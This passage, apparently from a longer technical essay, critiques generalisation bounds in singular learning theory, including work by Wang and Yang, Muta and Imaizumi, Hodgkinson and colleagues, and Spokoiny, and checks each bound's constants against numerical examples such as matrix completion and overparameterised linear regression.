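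This supplies part of the step missing from the defence. The effective learning coefficient controls the noise in the remainder for Gibbs posteriors when the temperature is high enough and $A$ is fixed.

In the earlier model with an unknown amplitude and direction, noise at $\beta=1$ lowers the free energy by about $\frac14\log p$, where $p$ is the dimension of the direction. At the higher temperature, $\beta=1/2$, the reduction is only about 0.35, even for large $p$ below $n$. But the bound does not cover the rest of the remainder. The constant and the amount of data needed to reach the plateau are both part of $\bar F$.

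### The constant returns with the expansion

Wang and Yang then replace $\bar F$ by its expansion, which turns the bracket into

$$\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+\log\frac2\delta+C_0.$$

They describe $C_0$ as independent of $n$, but it can still depend on $d$ because it bounds the constant that grew by 0.60 per parameter in the chain of gains.

In this example, the network again multiplies its input by $M$ numbers between −1 and 1, but now $M=100{,}000$ and there are 50,000 data points. The inputs are −1 or 1, the true function is zero, and the noise has unit variance. As before, $\bar F$ is practically zero. At $\beta=1/36$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound with $\bar F$ limits the average squared error to 0.011.

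This network has $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=100{,}000$, and any $C_0$ that works for every $n$ must be at least 1.1 million. Replacing $\bar F$ with the expansion then gives a bound of more than 2,500 on a squared error that can never exceed 1. With $\bar F$ itself, the theorem is valid and useful even though the network has twice as many parameters as data points.

### Matrix completion

Wang and Yang track the constant explicitly in one application. The task is to recover a $d_1\times d_2$ matrix of rank $r$ from $n$ noisy entries chosen at random. The model is a product $UV$ with inner dimension $H>r$, so it has $d=H(d_1+d_2)$ parameters. They calculate $\lambda$ exactly and give a constant $C_1$ of order

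$$H^2(d_1+d_2)\log\bigl(r\,d_1d_2(1+A)\bigr),$$

plus a part that depends on the true matrix and $\beta$.

Let $d_1=d_2=1{,}000$, $H=10$, $r=2$ and $n=10{,}000$. The model has 20,000 parameters, two for every observation. For a square matrix with $H+r$ even, their formula simplifies to

$$\lambda=\frac{d_1(H+r)-Hr}{2}-\frac{(H-r)^2}{8}=5{,}990-8=5{,}982,$$

with $m=1$. This is about 60% of both $d/2$ and $n$, so $\lambda$ isn't especially small here.

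| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| $\lambda\log n$ | about 55,000 |
| $H^2(d_1+d_2)\log(r\,d_1d_2)$ | about 2.9 million |
| Largest term of $C_1$, with its numerical factors | about 27 million |

The last row comes from the end of the proof, where the leading term is $9(H-r+2)^2(d_1+d_2-r)\log(2r\,d_1d_2)$.

$C_1$ is only an upper bound, and the true remainder is far below 27 million. If all entries lie between −1 and 1 and the noise is Gaussian with unit variance, no entry can be wrong by more than 2. $K$ is then at most 2, and the average penalty under the ordinary posterior is between 0 and $2n=20{,}000$. The remainder therefore averages between −55,000 and −35,000, so the expansion without it is too high at this sample size, whereas $C_1$ allows for a very large error in the other direction.

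Much of the excess in $C_1$ comes from the proof method. Wang and Yang integrate over one small box of parameters and discard the rest. For each redundant inner dimension, they shrink the box and multiply their bound on $K$ by another factor of $d_1d_2$.

Even with $C_1=0$, the bound would be uninformative in this example. The factor in front is at least $144/n$, so the $\lambda\log n$ term alone gives a bound of about 790 on a mean squared error that can't exceed 4.

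Wang and Yang point out that $\lambda$ falls much further below $d/2$ when the matrix is very unbalanced, such as when there are many users and few items. With 100,000 users, 50 items, $H=20$ and $r=1$, $d/2$ is about a million and $\lambda$ is about 50,000. But the leading term of $C_1$ is 6.4 billion, about 9,000 times $\lambda\log n$ at a million observations.

For ReLU networks, Wang and Yang combine their bound with Nagayasu and Watanabe's upper limit on $\lambda$, which doesn't grow with the size of the learner. Wang and Yang say only that the accompanying constant, $C_2$, doesn't depend on $n$. If $C_2$ comes from the region in Nagayasu and Watanabe's proof, its value increases by several for every redundant hidden unit.

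### A local uniform law with λ in the exponent

Muta and Imaizumi instead prove a uniform law near a single parameter. They bound the covering number of a set of loss functions, using balls of radius $\tau$. The distance between two loss functions is the largest difference between them on any data point.

Around a global minimum $w_0$ of the population loss, they prove that there is a ball of some radius $\delta$ whose covering number is at most

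$$\left(1+\frac{2G}{\tau-C\delta^2}\right)^{2\lambda(w_0)}\qquad\text{for }\tau>C\delta^2.$$

Classical bounds have $d$ in the exponent. Here $G$ bounds how fast the loss changes in the directions where the Hessian is positive, and $C$ bounds the curvature in the other directions.

The proof separates the $r$ directions with positive Hessian eigenvalues from the $d-r$ directions with zero eigenvalues. Under its assumptions, the loss on each data point has zero slope at $w_0$ in every zero-eigenvalue direction. Moving up to $\delta$ along these directions therefore changes the loss by only about $C\delta^2$, so balls larger than $C\delta^2$ need to cover only the other $r$ directions. The proof then uses the Hessian-rank bound to replace the resulting exponent, $r$, with the larger number $2\lambda$.

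Even so, the result can depend on $d$ through $G$, $C$ and $\delta$. Muta and Imaizumi define $G$ and $C$ from gradients and second derivatives with respect to all $d$ parameters, and they don't limit how $G$ and $C$ grow with $d$.

Suppose, for example, that the inputs and noise in the $a\cdot b$ model lie between −1 and 1. At a typical minimum where $a\cdot b=0$ and the weights are of order one, $r=1$ and $\lambda=1/2$ for any number of hidden units $H$. But the gradient of $a\cdot b$ there has length about $\sqrt{2H}$, so $G$ is about 1,400 when $H$ is a million.

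The proof also requires $\delta$ times the second derivative to be at most one, which limits $\delta$ to about $1/(2H)$, or $5\times10^{-7}$. The theorem's ball is therefore tiny compared with the distance between two random draws from a unit-variance Gaussian prior on the weights, which is about 2,000.

The minimum scale $C\delta^2$ matters too. From the covering number, Muta and Imaizumi derive a bound on the gap between population and empirical loss that holds throughout the ball with high probability:

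$$96\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda(w_0)\,G\,M}{n}}+C\delta^2+\eta,$$

where $M$ is the largest loss in the ball and $\eta$ is a margin that sets the probability. The middle term doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. In the $a\cdot b$ example it is negligible because the ball is so small, but the first term still exceeds the largest possible loss until $n$ reaches about 26 million. A one-parameter regression would learn the same function from far less data.

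The bound can differ between equally good minima. In Muta and Imaizumi's linear example with 26 parameters, one minimum has $\lambda=7$ and another has $\lambda=10.5$, so the exponent is smaller near the first.

The other conditions are strict. The model must contain the true distribution, the loss must be analytic (which excludes ReLU networks), and the trained parameters must lie inside the ball. A network that has memorized noisy labels generally fails the last condition.

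### Keeping the dataset fixed

Hodgkinson and colleagues keep the dataset fixed instead of letting $n$ grow. They take a network with $d>nk$ and change variables from the $d$ weights to the $nk$ training outputs.

Let $F(w)$ be the list of training outputs and $J$ its Jacobian, as before. The likelihood depends on the weights only through $F(w)$. One can therefore first integrate the prior over all weights that produce the same outputs $z$:

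$$\varphi^*(z)=\int_{F(w)=z}\frac{\varphi(w)}{\sqrt{\det(JJ^\top)}}\,dw.$$

This defines a dual model whose parameters are the $nk$ outputs and whose prior is $\varphi^*$. Hodgkinson and colleagues prove that this model has exactly the same marginal likelihood as the original, provided the original prior puts little enough weight near parameters where $J$ loses rank. The result does not require a limit in $n$ or $d$.

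In linear regression, the dual model can make the free energy easy to calculate at a sample size where the expansion is useless. Suppose there are 100 data points and a million weights, each with prior variance $10^{-6}$. The inputs are independent with unit variance, the true function is zero, and the noise is Gaussian with unit variance. The dual prior is then very close to a standard Gaussian on 100 outputs. The average penalty is 9.7, whereas $\lambda\log n$ is 2.3 million.

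Hodgkinson and colleagues next let the temperature go to zero, so that only exact fits to the labels $y$ count. The free energy then tends to $-\log\varphi^*(y)$. An unnormalized likelihood would add the term $\frac{nk}2\log\beta$, whose coefficient $nk/2$ is the same one that limited $\hat\lambda$ for interpolating networks. This coefficient can't help compare networks, because it is the same for every network that satisfies the paper's assumptions. The comparison depends on terms that Watanabe's expansion leaves in the remainder.

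To make those terms computable, they sharpen the prior to one proportional to $\varphi(w)^{1/\tau}$ and let $\tau$ go to zero after the temperature. Write $w_\varphi$ for the prior's peak and $w^*$ for the exact fit with the highest prior density. The free energy becomes

$$\frac1\tau\log\frac{\varphi(w_\varphi)}{\varphi(w^*)}+\frac12\log\det(JJ^\top)+\frac{nk}2\log(2\pi\tau)+\frac12\log\kappa,$$

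with $J$ evaluated at $w^*$, plus errors that vanish in the two limits. (Their printed theorem has $\pi\tau$ in the third term, but the proof gives $2\pi\tau$.)

The first term measures how far the weights must be from the prior's peak to fit the data. The determinant measures sharpness, or how strongly the training outputs respond to changes in the weights. The last term compares the curvature of $-\log\varphi$ along the surface of exact fits with its curvature at the peak.

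The interpolating information criterion is $2/(nk)$ times the minimum of this expression over $\tau$, without its constants. For linear regression with one output, a Gaussian prior and input matrix $X$, it reduces to

$$2\log\lVert w^*\rVert+\frac1n\log\det(XX^\top)-\log n,$$

where $w^*$ is the shortest weight vector that fits the data.

| | Watanabe's expansion | Interpolating information criterion |
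|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $d$ and the temperature | $d$, $n$ and the dataset |
| Limit | $n\to\infty$ | Temperature to zero, then $\tau\to0$ |
| Relevant parameters | Minima of the population loss | Exact fits to the training data |
| Degeneracy | Allowed, and sets $\lambda$ and $m$ | $J$ must have full rank $nk$ at every exact fit |
| Best parameters | A set of almost any shape | A single exact fit with the highest prior density |
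| Role of the prior | Mostly in the constant | In the leading term |

The requirement of a single best fit is hard to meet with neural networks, because relabelling the $H$ hidden units gives $H!$ equally good fits when every weight has the same Gaussian prior. If these fits are all distinct and isolated, subtracting $\log H!$ from the free energy accounts for them, as before. A continuous family of best fits would need a different calculation.

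Hodgkinson and colleagues tested the criterion with linear regression on random features of 1,000 MNIST images at a time. They used the BIC when there were fewer features than images and their own criterion when there were more. Away from the point where the number of features equals the number of images, the combined curve reproduced double descent, in which test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the model grows.

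The errors in their formula are of order $\tau$ with $d$ held fixed, although they describe the criterion as non-asymptotic in $d$ and $n$. For linear regression with a Gaussian prior, the formula is exact at every $\tau$. For a nonlinear network, the approximation integrates over a surface of dimension $d-nk$, and the theorem doesn't establish how the error grows with that dimension. The $\tau$ that minimizes the expression also needn't be small.

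### An effective dimension for regular models

Theorems that do track such errors exist for regular models. Spokoiny (2022), in *Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation*, bounds how far the posterior is from a Gaussian when the log-likelihood is concave and the prior is Gaussian. The bound replaces $d$ by an effective dimension, $p_G=\operatorname{tr}\bigl(D^2(D^2+G^2)^{-1}\bigr)$, where $D^2$ is the curvature of the negative log-likelihood at the posterior's peak and $G^2$ is the inverse of the prior's covariance. A direction adds almost 1 to $p_G$ if the data constrain it much more than the prior does, and almost 0 if the prior constrains it much more. For a quadratic loss, $p_G$ is exactly twice the effective learning coefficient $\lambda(n)$. The posterior concentrates around its peak if $p_G$ is far below $n$, and the Gaussian approximation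 has an error of order $\sqrt{p_G^3/n}$. With ten curvatures of 1, a million of $10^{-12}$ and 50,000 data points, $p_G$ is about 10, so the bound is about 0.33 times a constant that measures how far the loss is from quadratic. Katsevich and Spokoiny (2025), in *A unified theory of the high-dimensional Laplace approximation*, require only that $n$ be far above the square of an effective dimension, apart from factors that depend on the model. For one class of inverse problems, their error bound doesn't depend on $d$ at all. Both papers bound the distance between distributions rather than the free energy, and both assume a posterior with a single highest peak and positive curvature there. The defence needs a similar theorem for the free energy of singular models, whose best parameters form surfaces, with $\lambda(n)$ in place of $p_G$ and explicit conditions on the prior.
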